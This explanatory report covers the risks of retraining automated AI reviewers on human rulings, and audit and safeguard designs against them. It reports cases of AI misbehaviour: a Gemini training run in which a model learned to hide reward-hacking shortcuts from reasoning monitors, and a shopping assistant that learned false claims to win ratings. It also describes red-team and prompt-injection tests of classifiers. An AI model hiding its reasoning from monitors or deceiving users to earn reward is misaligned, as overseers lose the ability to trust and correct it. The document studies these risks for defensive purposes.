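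Ensign and colleagues then simulated 1,000 days of patrols using data from Oakland. They paired the area with the most recorded incidents with the next highest area in one simulation and a randomly chosen area in another. Based on estimated drug use, the top area should have received 56.7% of patrols in the first simulation and 61.0% in the second, but its share rose to 100% in both. The records had exaggerated the difference from the start, with 609 incidents in the top area and 7 in the random one, although estimated daily drug use was only 56% higher in the top area.

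Residents' reports of crime don't depend on where police go, and adding them to the data reduced the error but didn't remove it. Ignoring some of the crimes that police find in areas they visit often worked better. For example, if police spend 90% of their days in one area, the system ignores 90% of the crimes they find there. With this change, the simulated patrols approached the correct shares. The method is related to inverse-probability weighting, so it also requires overlap, meaning that police must sometimes visit every area.

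An operator could create the same loop by counting denials and escalating more of the kinds of request that people had denied most often. Recording approvals too would partly guard against this, since the operator could then calculate what share of each kind people denied. The urn doesn't record the equivalent of approvals, because a visit that finds nothing leaves it unchanged. But even an accurate denial rate can't correct the reviewer's scores for requests that people no longer see. In the three-round example, the reviewer stops escalating requests partly because people approved similar ones before.

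### Error amplification in intensive care

In medicine, a model's mistake can change the outcome that doctors later record. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death and the doctors believe it, they may replace treatment with palliative care. The patient may die as a result, and the prediction will then look correct in the record.

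The researchers simulated this with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death, they changed the patient's label from survival to death, then updated the model on the altered data. At the start, the model wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors. After each update they reset the threshold to keep this false positive rate at 20% on the data collected so far, but because some of those labels were wrong, the true rate kept rising.

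The model's AUROC hardly changed because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, so an operator who monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem. A model in this loop can even seem to improve, because it appears to predict a larger share of the recorded deaths. Adam and colleagues therefore suggest treating a sudden rise in that share after deployment as a warning sign.

A large amount of clean training data gave some protection. In one test with a fixed threshold, the false positive rate of a model trained on 100 patients rose from 20% to 45.6% after 30 new cases. The rate for a model trained on 1,000 patients was still 19.2% after 20 new cases.

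In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues looked for ways to slow this amplification. When the initial false positive rate was 20%, larger neural networks deteriorated more than simple models because they could fit the wrong labels better. Frequent updates did little extra damage if the researchers kept all the old data, but considerably more if they discarded it as new data arrived.

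Methods for finding mislabelled cases mostly failed. They work best on random errors, but these errors followed the model's own pattern. On a credit-risk dataset, none of the three methods tested found the wrong labels better than chance. The best method on the hospital data was a crude rule that discarded every new case in which the model had predicted death.

Human correction limited deterioration more than a cautious threshold did. When people corrected a random half of the errors made by a model with a 20% false positive rate, it deteriorated less than an uncorrected model with a 10% rate. Changing the threshold removes only the errors near it, while random corrections also remove some of the model's most confident errors.

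An automated reviewer's mistake doesn't usually make a safe command dangerous, so the feedback loop would have to work by influencing the person's ruling. Its strength depends on how often people follow a wrong recommendation, which varied widely in the experiments described earlier. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study in which caseworkers largely disregarded software that recommended programmes for jobseekers. If people disregarded an automated reviewer in the same way, its mistakes would have little effect on the rulings used to retrain it.

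Neither of the medical studies tested language models. A language model's extensive earlier training might protect it, as the larger hospital dataset did, but its size also lets it learn individual mistakes more easily.

Correct predictions can also corrupt the data. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that if a risk score already drives interventions, a new score trained on the results will be miscalibrated. Suppose a reviewer blocks a dangerous kind of command, and the operator then trains a replacement on incident reports. The reports will contain no harm from those commands because they were blocked, so the new reviewer may learn that they are safe.

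### The case against freezing the reviewer

An operator could avoid these loops by never retraining the reviewer, but it would then go out of date. In their first study, Adam and colleagues measured both problems on the hospital records in date order. A model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did much worse than one updated regularly with correct labels, but better than one updated with labels corrupted by that model's own mistakes.

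In the three-round example, a change in the incoming cases can outweigh the savings from retraining. Suppose that in round three, attackers send 50 extra harmful requests of a kind that the reviewer used to escalate but has since learned to approve. A frozen reviewer would escalate all 50, and the careful person would deny about 40. The retrained reviewer would approve all 50. At the costs used earlier, those 40 extra approvals cost 4,000, while the retrained reviewer saves 470 in reviews that round.

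The comparison can also favor the retrained reviewer. If the attackers use a trick that both reviewers escalate at first, rulings can teach the retrained one to block it, while the frozen one needs a person every time. If programmers adopt harmless new tools, a frozen reviewer keeps interrupting them, which could add to the approval fatigue that makes rulings unreliable.

An operator can also keep a reviewer up to date without training it on rulings, by adding new tools to the written policy, giving the reviewer more context or replacing the underlying model with a better one. If a ruling prompts a policy change, a person has at least had to decide what the ruling means for other cases.

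### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must remove or minimise the risk that a system's biased outputs will affect the data it later takes in. If such loops arise, developers must counter them with "appropriate mitigation measures". The Article doesn't specify a method or a numerical limit.

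The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law available on EUR-Lex, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Developers of high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date generally don't have to comply unless they significantly change the design, so it may matter whether retraining counts as such a change.

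Annex III includes uses such as recruitment and access to public benefits. A reviewer that screens job applications would probably fall under the rule, while one that checks a coding agent's commands or ordinary social media posts probably would not. It is unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its operator retrains it only occasionally.

The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which allows organisations to process sensitive personal data under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct certain serious biases. For some systems, it specifically mentions cases where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". An operator may need such data to discover, for example, that retraining has made a reviewer harsher towards one ethnic group. For those systems, the Article permits this check but doesn't require it.

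## Keeping rulings for audit only

An operator worried about feedback loops can keep human rulings out of the automated reviewer and use them only to measure how well it works. This prevents the reviewer from learning people's mistakes, but also from learning from their corrections.

### What the design allows

In an audit-only design, a ruling still decides the case that prompted it. If a person denies a request, the agent can't go ahead. The ruling then goes only to an audit team. The engineers who train the automated reviewer, write its policy or set its thresholds don't see it, and no system stores it as a precedent.

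The audit team uses the rulings to calculate a few figures, each with a margin of error. These might include how often requests at each score were harmful, and how many harmful requests the reviewer approved.

Audit results must be able to change something, or there is little reason to run the audit. A reasonable compromise is to use them only to decide whether to put a version of the reviewer into service, keep it there or withdraw it. If a version fails, the engineers have to find the cause in other data. This is still a little feedback, since withdrawing a version changes later decisions, but a pass or a fail gives the engineers far less to fit the reviewer to than 500 labelled cases would.

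### The argument for withholding rulings

The main argument for the design has four premises:

1. The people responsible for a reviewer need to know how often it is wrong.
2. To find out, they must compare its decisions with judgements that did not shape it.
3. Once the operator has trained or tuned the reviewer on a ruling, its agreement with that ruling is no longer independent evidence that it is right.
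4. Careful human rulings are the main source of independent judgements about real cases.

The operator must therefore withhold some rulings, but not necessarily all of them. Withholding the rest is justified only if training on them would do more harm than good, which depends on how reliable the rulings are.

An extreme case illustrates the third premise. A reviewer that had memorised the careful person's 500 rulings would agree with all of them, including the 60 that were wrong, and the operator would learn nothing from its perfect score about how it would handle the next 500 requests.

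Testing the reviewer on new requests solves that problem only if the people who rule on them are better informed than those whose rulings trained the reviewer. In the setup-script example, the reviewer learned to approve scripts that people couldn't check. If the same people audit a fresh sample of its approvals, they will pass nearly all the harmful scripts again.

### Overfitting to a test set

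Engineers can spoil a test set without training on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen as if by coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used half of the records for training and reserved the other half, the holdout, for testing.

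A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training set. She checked each one against the holdout and kept it only if the correlation there had the same sign and was large enough. About 5% of the attributes pass such a check by chance. When she combined 500 of them into a classifier, it scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, but did no better than guessing on new data. Although she used the holdout only to check attributes, selecting them this way fitted the classifier to chance patterns in the holdout.

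The same paper describes a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout data. It calculates each figure the analyst wants to check on both the training set and the holdout. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, so she learns only that her figure holds up. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The number of questions that a holdout of n cases can support grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of answers that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than n². In the coin-flip experiment, with a threshold of 4 percentage points, the program's answers were off by up to about 4 points.

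An operator could run a program like this on audited rulings to check, for example, the reviewer's accuracy on escalated requests. It would not work for missed harms. Only 0.43% of approvals in the invented example are harmful, so a program with a tolerance of 4 points would accept a claim that none are. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so reducing the tolerance from 4 points to 0.2 would take 400 times as many cases.

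*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a simpler method that reveals less: a holdout that returns only yes or no. Dwork and colleagues use some arithmetic to show why this helps. Ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, so the engineers can be led to at most 1,024 different next versions. Suppose each of those versions is bad and has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that the version they build passes by luck is then at most about one in a thousand.

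### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Training can also ruin a measure by teaching the model to control it. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

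Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

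If the signs in the solutions reliably indicate how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who counted only mentions would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on the technique they use to detect misbehaviour, because the model will learn to defeat it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, however, found that light training against a monitor of the model's reasoning could make agents both more capable and better aligned. The amount of damage seems to depend on how heavily the developer trains against the monitor.

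The analogy with rulings is only partial. Training can directly change a model's reasoning, because the model writes it, but can't change what a person decided. Supervised imitation also gives a reviewer no reward for hiding anything. An operator who has trained on last month's rulings can collect new ones this month, whereas a developer who has taught a model not to mention shortcuts can't get honest reasoning back by asking the model for more reasoning.

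The analogy is closer if the operator rewards the reviewer for agreement and people see its explanation before they rule. The reviewer can then influence the rulings, much as Google's model influenced what developers could read. Even if the reviewer is only trained to imitate rulings, its disagreements with people become a worse guide to error, because training removes disagreements even where the person was wrong, by teaching the reviewer the same mistake.

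### What each kind of ruling can measure

Rulings on escalated cases aren't representative of all requests, even if they are kept out of training. Auditors can use the rulings on the 500 escalated requests to check whether the reviewer's scores in that range are right and which way its errors tend to go, but not to find how many harmful requests it approved, because no human ruled on the approved requests.

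| Question | Rulings that can answer it |
|---|---|
| How often are requests in the escalated range harmful? | Rulings on escalated requests |
| How many harmful requests does the reviewer approve? | Rulings on a random sample of approvals |
| How many harmless requests does it deny? | Rulings on a random sample of denials |
| How often are the rulings themselves wrong? | A second, more careful ruling on a random sample of cases |

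Users' overrides in Codex partly answer the third question. But they cover only the denials that the agent could not work around, and a user may override a correct denial.

A simple rule gives the size of a random audit. If a share p of approvals is harmful, the chance that n random approvals include no harmful ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). That chance is 5% when np is about 3. So if an audit of n random cases finds no harm, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

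3/n.

At the costs used earlier, approving a request is worthwhile if its chance of being harmful is below 1%. To show that approvals meet that standard on average, an operator would need to audit about 300 of them and find none harmful. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000. If an audit of n approvals finds one harmful request, the upper limit on the harmful rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

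The rule holds only if the auditor recognises every harmful request she sees. If she catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(sn). After 300 clean audits, the limit is about 1.3% for the careful person, who catches 80%, and about 7% for the tired person, who catches 14%. Using better auditors can therefore lower the limit far more than auditing more cases.

A random audit of practical size reveals little about very rare disasters. To show that fewer than one approval in a million leads to a catastrophe, an operator would have to check three million approvals. Trębacz and colleagues test Auto-review's safety on synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous situations. Synthetic tests can show whether a reviewer recognises a danger, but not how often that danger occurs.

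### Combining a few rulings with many scores

Having a model grade every approval takes much less human time than having people do it, but the model's grades may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine them with a small number of human labels. The model grades everything, people label a random sample, and the sample reveals how far off the model is on average. Let f(x) be the model's grade, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and let y be the correct answer. The estimated rate of harm is

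(average of f over all N cases) − (average of f − y over the n labelled cases).

Suppose a second model grades the 9,300 approvals in the invented example and flags 130 as harmful, of which 30 really are. It also misses 10 harmful ones. Based on its grades alone, the harmful rate is 1.40%. People then check a random sample of 930 approvals. In a typical sample, the model has flagged 13 of the 930, and people find that 4 of the 930 are harmful. The model therefore overstates the rate by 9/930, or 0.97 percentage points, and subtracting that from 1.40% gives the true rate of 0.43%.

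The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, but a bad model can make it less precise. An audit of 930 without any model has a typical error of about 19 harmful requests either way. Using this model raises the error to about 31, because it makes 110 mistakes in identifying 40 harmful requests, and those mistakes add noise. A better model that flagged 40 requests, 32 of them harmful, would reduce the error to about 12.

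*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the model's grades by an adjustable weight. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with the right weight it is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. In the example with the worse model, a weight of about 0.23 reduces the typical error from 31 to 17, which is hardly better than the 19 from human labels alone. So when harm is rare, a mediocre second model saves very little human work.

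In its basic form, the method requires the labelled cases to come from the same distribution as the rest, so the operator can't use escalated cases to correct grades on approvals. The model must also be independent of the labels. If the operator trains the second model on the 930 audited rulings, it may match all of them, which would remove the correction. If the model still flags 1.40% of the other approvals, the operator will then estimate about 120 harmful ones instead of 40.

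The labels are also the standard the method corrects towards, so any bias in the auditor's rulings will bias the estimate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) works out how many human labels such a combination needs, but still treats expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment.

### Test sets at Anthropic

Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions shows how hard it is to keep data for audit only, since the engineers also tuned the classifier's first stage on it. The set contains only actions that an employee denied or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. It is small because a case can be added only when Claude attempts something dangerous in a real session and someone records and labels it.

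Anthropic also used the set to compare designs, and choosing the best of several versions on so few cases can make the winner look better than it is. If five versions each truly missed 17% of overeager actions and made unrelated mistakes, the best would typically miss only about 11% of these 52. Real versions share most of their mistakes, so the effect would be smaller. Anthropic plans to keep adding to the set and could reserve the new cases for testing. Even if a classifier caught all 52, the 3/n rule would only put its miss rate below about 6%.

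Apollo Research's test of the same classifier was much closer to a true audit. In a two-week pilot, Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and some of its successful attacks. It kept a separate set, which Anthropic never saw, to test the strengthened classifier.

Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. That figure alone would be weak evidence of improvement on new attacks, because it includes attacks the engineers had studied. But it fits the result on the unseen set, where the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12%, those changes would bring it down to about 8%. So the improvement on unseen attacks was probably almost as large as on the ones Apollo had shared.

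An operator could use the same arrangement for rulings instead of Apollo's attacks, with an outside body that holds the cases and reports only the totals. But the held-out set loses some of its value each time someone revises the system because of its results. If Anthropic revises the classifier again because of Apollo's result, a second test on the same attacks will be less independent than the first.

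Anthropic commissioned another held-out test from Trajectory Labs, which tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The 3/n rule should use the 72 scenarios rather than the 720 attempts, because repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. This gives an upper limit of about 4% on the success rate of such attacks, instead of 0.4%. Even the 4% limit assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that a real attacker might try.

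### Tax returns and page views

Tax authorities faced the same selection problem long before AI companies did. The US Internal Revenue Service chooses most returns for audit because they look suspicious, so ordinary audits can't show how much tax goes unpaid overall. The agency estimates that total through its National Research Program, which audits returns chosen at random, with some kinds of taxpayer sampled more heavily than others. Because auditors overlook some hidden income, the agency adds an estimate of what they missed.

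The agency also uses the programme's results to update the formula that picks returns for ordinary audits, so the programme isn't audit-only. Because the agency keeps drawing new samples, it can train the formula on one year's random audits and test it on a later year's. An operator with a steady flow of requests could do the same.

Social networks use random samples to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. Because this measure counts views instead of posts, a violating post counts for more when more people see it. Manickavasagam (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describes a system that has run daily for over a year. It draws a sample of views, favouring posts that many people saw or that a model rates as risky, then weights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. The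 same sample can be used for many breakdowns, such as by country or by the age of the content.

In that system, a language model labels the sampled posts, and its developers check it against a set of posts with trusted labels. This makes daily measurement affordable, but the estimate depends on the labelling model's accuracy. If that model misses the same violations as the model that enforces the rules, the measured prevalence will be too low. The trusted set is the only protection against this error, so the developers must not use it to tune the labelling model's instructions.

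### When the audit finds an error

The most obvious objection to audit-only rulings is that the operator knows about mistakes and lets them continue. Meta's uncorrected image bank showed how bad this can be. Suppose an audit finds that the reviewer approves a script that uploads passwords, and the script turns up 50 times a month. At the costs used earlier, the error would add up to 5,000 a month, more than five times the cost of the whole audit of 930 approvals, which is too much to accept for the sake of a clean test set.

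The operator should fix the error and stop using the case for testing. The operator also has to retire the rest of the sample and draw a new one for the next test. If the audit of 930 approvals finds 4 harmful ones and the operator hands only those to the engineers, the other 926 contain no missed harms, so even the unrepaired reviewer would get a perfect score on them.

A second objection is that people have to answer the same questions repeatedly. In the three-round example, retraining saved 300 reviews in round two and 420 in round three, and under an audit-only design a person would have done all 720. Some of that work is useful, because repeated rulings can expose an earlier mistake. But repeated prompts also cause approval fatigue, which makes the rulings of little use even for an audit.

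This objection is strong against withholding every ruling on escalated cases, but much weaker against withholding rulings from random audits. Random audits mostly cover requests that the reviewer already settles without asking anyone, so training on those rulings would prevent few repeated questions.

The hardest objection to answer is that rulings still reach the reviewer through its engineers. Dwork and colleagues count it as reusing a holdout when an analyst makes decisions after seeing its results. An engineer who learns that 8% of approved setup scripts are harmful will write a rule about setup scripts, even if she never sees an individual ruling. The rule may well be good, but the next audit on the same cases will no longer be independent.

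Drawing fresh cases avoids most of this problem. If the engineers finish a version on Friday and the audit covers only requests that arrive from Monday on, they can't have fitted the version to those requests. A fixed set like Anthropic's 52 actions doesn't prevent such fitting, and neither does a held-out set once its results have guided a revision.

But fresh cases don't help if the measure is a poor target. Suppose managers judge the engineers by how often users override the reviewer. The engineers can lower that rate by making the reviewer more lenient, and the rate will then fall in every month's fresh data. The reviewer would have been tuned to its users' preferences even though no ruling entered its training data. To detect that, the operator would need people who don't benefit from a low override rate to audit a random sample of approvals.

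## Training on some rulings under safeguards

An automated reviewer trained on every human ruling learns people's mistakes along with their corrections. Instead of withholding all the rulings and losing the corrections, an operator can train on only some of the rulings, limit what they can change, or check them before the reviewer learns from them.

### Splitting the rulings at random

The simplest compromise is to randomly assign each escalated case to a training half or an audit half before anyone rules on it. In the invented example, the operator would train on 250 rulings a month and use the other 250 only to measure the reviewer. This needs no extra reviews, but the reviewer has half as many rulings to learn from, and the margin of error on the denial rate grows from about 4 percentage points to about 5.

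Testing the reviewer on the audit half shows whether it has only memorised its training cases. But if the same request keeps coming back, near-identical copies end up in both halves and the test doesn't detect the memorising. The operator should therefore keep related requests in the same half, for example by grouping them by project.

The audit half can't expose mistakes that people make consistently, such as approving setup scripts they can't check, because it contains the same mistakes. Both halves also contain only escalated cases.

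An operator with steady traffic may not need to give up half of the training data. It can use June's rulings first to test the version then in use and afterward to help train July's version, as with the random tax audits described earlier.

### Changing only a threshold or a curve

The operator can use all the rulings but let them change very little. Platt scaling, the single fitted curve mentioned earlier, adjusts scores with just two numbers, a and b:

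log-odds of new score = a × log-odds of old score + b.

Multiplying the odds by a constant is the special case where a is 1. As long as a is positive, the ranking of requests doesn't change, so approvals of unreadable scripts can't teach the reviewer that scripts are safer than deletions. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't memorise 500 cases, and the operator can undo the change by restoring the old values. But the curve can't correct a ranking that is already wrong, and it reproduces any average error in the rulings.

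The correction also extends to scores at which nobody has ruled. Suppose the reviewer scored half of the 500 requests at 30% and half at 70%, and people denied 14% of the first group and 34% of the second, which is still 24% overall. The curve that fits both groups has a = 0.68 and b = −1.24. It turns a score of 3% into 2.7%, so the reviewer still escalates the request. Multiplying all the odds by the constant that gives 24% overall turns 3% into 0.8%, so the reviewer approves it. Nobody has ruled on a request scored at 3%, so we can't tell from the data which correction is better there. It is safest to apply either one only within the range of scores that people have ruled on.

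Moving a threshold is an even smaller change, but it tends to go in one direction. If people approve nearly everything just above the lower threshold, their rulings are direct evidence for raising it. Direct evidence for lowering it can only come from requests just below it, which the reviewer approves without escalating. The upper threshold has the same problem in reverse. Unless random checks supply the missing evidence, operators will therefore tend to narrow the range between the thresholds and escalate less and less.

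### Blind rulings and panels

In a blind ruling, the person decides the case before she sees the automated reviewer's recommendation. She may change her mind after seeing it, and her final ruling settles the case, but the operator trains the reviewer on her first ruling. In the earlier example, a person who copied the recommendation on half of the cases corrected 66 of the reviewer's errors instead of 132, so blind rulings would double the corrections. When the operator uses reinforcement learning, blind rulings also remove the reward for a persuasive explanation.

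The extra step takes a little time. A harder problem is that in Codex and Claude Code, the programmer gets a prompt only when the reviewer has flagged an action, so she can guess its decision. A moderation team could hide the decision by mixing randomly chosen cases the reviewer approved into the same queue. Doing that to programmers would bring back the prompts the reviewer was supposed to remove. Blind rulings also don't prevent mistakes that people make without the reviewer's influence.

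A panel can catch some of the wrong rulings. If two more people, who are as careful as the first and whose mistakes are unrelated, rule on all 500 requests and the majority decides, wrong rulings fall from 60 to about 22. The third person is needed only when the first two disagree, in about 104 cases, so the panel requires about 604 extra reviews rather than 1,000.

Voting makes rulings worse when most panel members are usually wrong. The tired person approved 86% of harmful requests, and a majority of three such people would approve about 95%. A panel also can't give permission on a programmer's behalf, so its members should rule only on what an action would do.

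When careful reviewers on a panel keep disagreeing, the operator probably needs a clearer policy more than it needs more rulings. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that fraud investigators can disagree about the same case, and that this uncertainty differs from a model's lack of experience. It recommends choosing cases for labelling where the model lacks experience.

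### Learning from later outcomes

If harm comes to light later, the operator can train on the outcome instead of the human ruling. In card fraud, for example, customers eventually report many of the payments they didn't make.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) studied fraud detectors that send alerts to investigators, whose rulings come back quickly. The vast majority of transactions in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' setting get a label only several days later, after customers have had time to complain. The researchers compared a model trained on both kinds of label together with two separate models whose outputs they combined. On two real datasets, the separate models gave substantially better alert precision, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud. The researchers credit a faster response to changes in fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit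 Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same arrangement, which amounts to

score = w × feedback model + (1 − w) × delayed-label model,

where w is between 0 and 1. This is a practical way to limit the influence of rulings without discarding them, since a small w means that even a badly trained feedback model can't move the score far. Alert precision does not reveal how much fraud both models missed, however.

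Another advantage of outcomes over rulings is that they also cover requests the reviewer approved by itself. If half of all harm came to light within a month, the operator in the invented example would learn of about 20 of the reviewer's 40 harmful approvals and 10 of the person's 20. But the other harmful approvals would be recorded as harmless, and denied requests never run, so they have no outcomes. The operator must also wait for the harm to happen and then trace it back to a request.

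Simulating the outcome avoids the wait. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants in two ways. In one, a simulated customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, the customer first learned how the purchase would turn out. With immediate ratings, the assistant learned to make false claims, for example that a television had 8K resolution. In a study with 200 people, half then shopped with one kind of assistant and half with the other:

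| Measure | Immediate feedback | Feedback after outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Based on the first row, an operator would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. Liang and colleagues also argue that the simulation can be useful even if it is inaccurate. Its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

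An operator could try something similar by running an escalated command in a disposable copy of the project and showing the programmer what changed before she rules. The operator would then have outcomes even for requests she denies. This approach would miss effects outside the copy, such as an upload to a server that the copy can't reach, and Liang and colleagues did not test it on rulings.

### Trusting experts where they agree

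Training labels can also combine rulings with outcomes. In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues used expert agreement to fill in missing labels in the child-maltreatment data described earlier. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) develops this idea into a fuller method that uses experts' decisions as labels where the experts are consistent with one another, and observed outcomes everywhere else.

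The 2018 data covered 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children, with over 800 facts recorded for each referral. The outcome was whether the child was living away from home at some point in the 730 days after the call. Call workers consider a wider range of harms, so a model trained only on placements learns something narrower than what they are trying to judge. The researchers call this a construct gap.

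The fuller method works in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded facts.
2. Among the cases where this model is confident, find those where its confidence reflects agreement across experts.
3. Label those cases with the experts' decision and the other cases with the observed outcome, then train the final model on the combined labels.

The second step is difficult because only one worker assesses each call, so there are no direct disagreements to count. The method uses influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction would change if some training cases had more or less weight. Suppose the model gives a call a 96% chance of investigation. If 20 workers handled similar calls, reducing the weight of any one worker's cases should hardly change the prediction. If the prediction falls to 60% without one worker's cases, it reflects her habits rather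 than a consensus.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, in its later journal version, reports that the method narrowed the construct gap and predicted better than training on outcomes alone or decisions alone, both in the child-welfare data and in clinical simulations. The simpler 2018 version did not change overall performance on the real data, probably because the model could confidently predict a dismissal for only a few calls.

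The method fails when experts agree for a bad reason, because it records their shared mistake as the correct answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) left the effect of shared misconceptions and biases to future work. A coding reviewer could fail this way on setup scripts. If nearly all programmers approve the scripts because nobody can see what they contain, the method counts their approvals as expert agreement and labels the scripts harmless, even when an incident report shows otherwise. An operator should therefore compare the "consistent" cases with known outcomes before trusting them.

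Experts' private knowledge causes less trouble. De-Arteaga and colleagues noted about the 2018 version that if facts missing from the data lead experts to decide similar cases differently, the method doesn't count those cases as consistent. The missing facts therefore don't cause it to add new errors, though it doesn't supply them either.

The method needs no extra reviews, but it needs many people ruling on similar cases, along with some outcomes. A large moderation team can meet both requirements, but a programmer who rules only on her own agent's commands can't.

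### Turning rulings into written rules

Suppose 30 rulings in a month concern a new package manager. People approved 28 requests and denied two, both of which involved packages from outside the company's registry. A person or a language model can draft a rule that allows installation from the company registry and escalates all other requests. The operator then runs the draft against last month's log to list every decision it would have changed. The person responsible for the policy reads a sample of these decisions before approving the rule.

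Writing the rule forces someone to ask why people ruled as they did, which training on the labels doesn't. A single careless approval is unlikely to shape the rule, because it is compared with 29 other cases. However, the approver may sign a plausible draft without reading the sample, or all 30 rulings may share a mistake. The rule is based on escalated cases, so the log check matters most for requests the reviewer used to settle alone. The process takes hours of an experienced person's time, and some patterns are too subtle to put into words.

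Fraud teams use rules in a more limited way, to influence the model without deciding any case directly. Investigators write short "labelling functions", each of which marks transactions that fit some pattern, and software such as Snorkel combines their output into training labels. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* notes that this works only if investigators can spot patterns quickly. Each investigator who searches for fraud also introduces their own selection bias, and the survey found no research on its effects.

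### Adding audited approvals to the training data

None of the methods that rely only on rulings can teach the reviewer about requests it approved without a ruling. For that, the operator can train on randomly audited approvals as well, minimising

Σ wᵢ × loss(yᵢ, qᵢ),

where yᵢ is the ruling, qᵢ is the reviewer's prediction and wᵢ is the number of requests that the case represents. An escalated case has a weight of 1. If people audit 150 of the 9,300 approvals, each has a weight of 62.

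This weighting corrects the selection but magnifies the auditor's mistakes. There is a 52% chance that 150 approvals will include no harmful request. If the auditor wrongly denies 1% of the harmless ones, her errors will count, on average, as about 93 harmful requests, when there are really 40. Capping the weights at 10 would reduce the effect of her errors, but it would also make harmful requests look nearly four times as common as they are. Reviewing each denial a second time, as in the audits described earlier, is a better remedy.

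### Telling the model how each example was judged

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, train on bad feedback but label each prompt with a description of the evaluator. In deployment, they change the label to describe a better evaluator than any used in training. They hope the model will have learned how its behaviour should vary with the evaluator, and will extend that pattern to the better one.

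One experiment trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to check users' answers to one-digit additions. The model earned a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and a reward of s for endorsing it, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how easily flattery worked on the evaluator. A label expressed s as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. In deployment the label read 0%. One control had no labels, and another had labels shuffled so that they no longer matched the rewards.

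| Training | Responses endorsing a wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The trained models' figures are averages over nine runs. In six runs the model learned to use the label, and in the other three it remained sycophantic. An earlier post about the method, *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, reports that success on this task depended heavily on details such as putting the label in bold.

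The unlabelled control is also a weak baseline. Since s averaged 1, endorsing a wrong answer earned as much reward on average as correcting it, so the control's training didn't favour honesty. A stronger control would have trained only on the examples where s was below 1 and honesty earned more reward. Harris and colleagues don't report that comparison.

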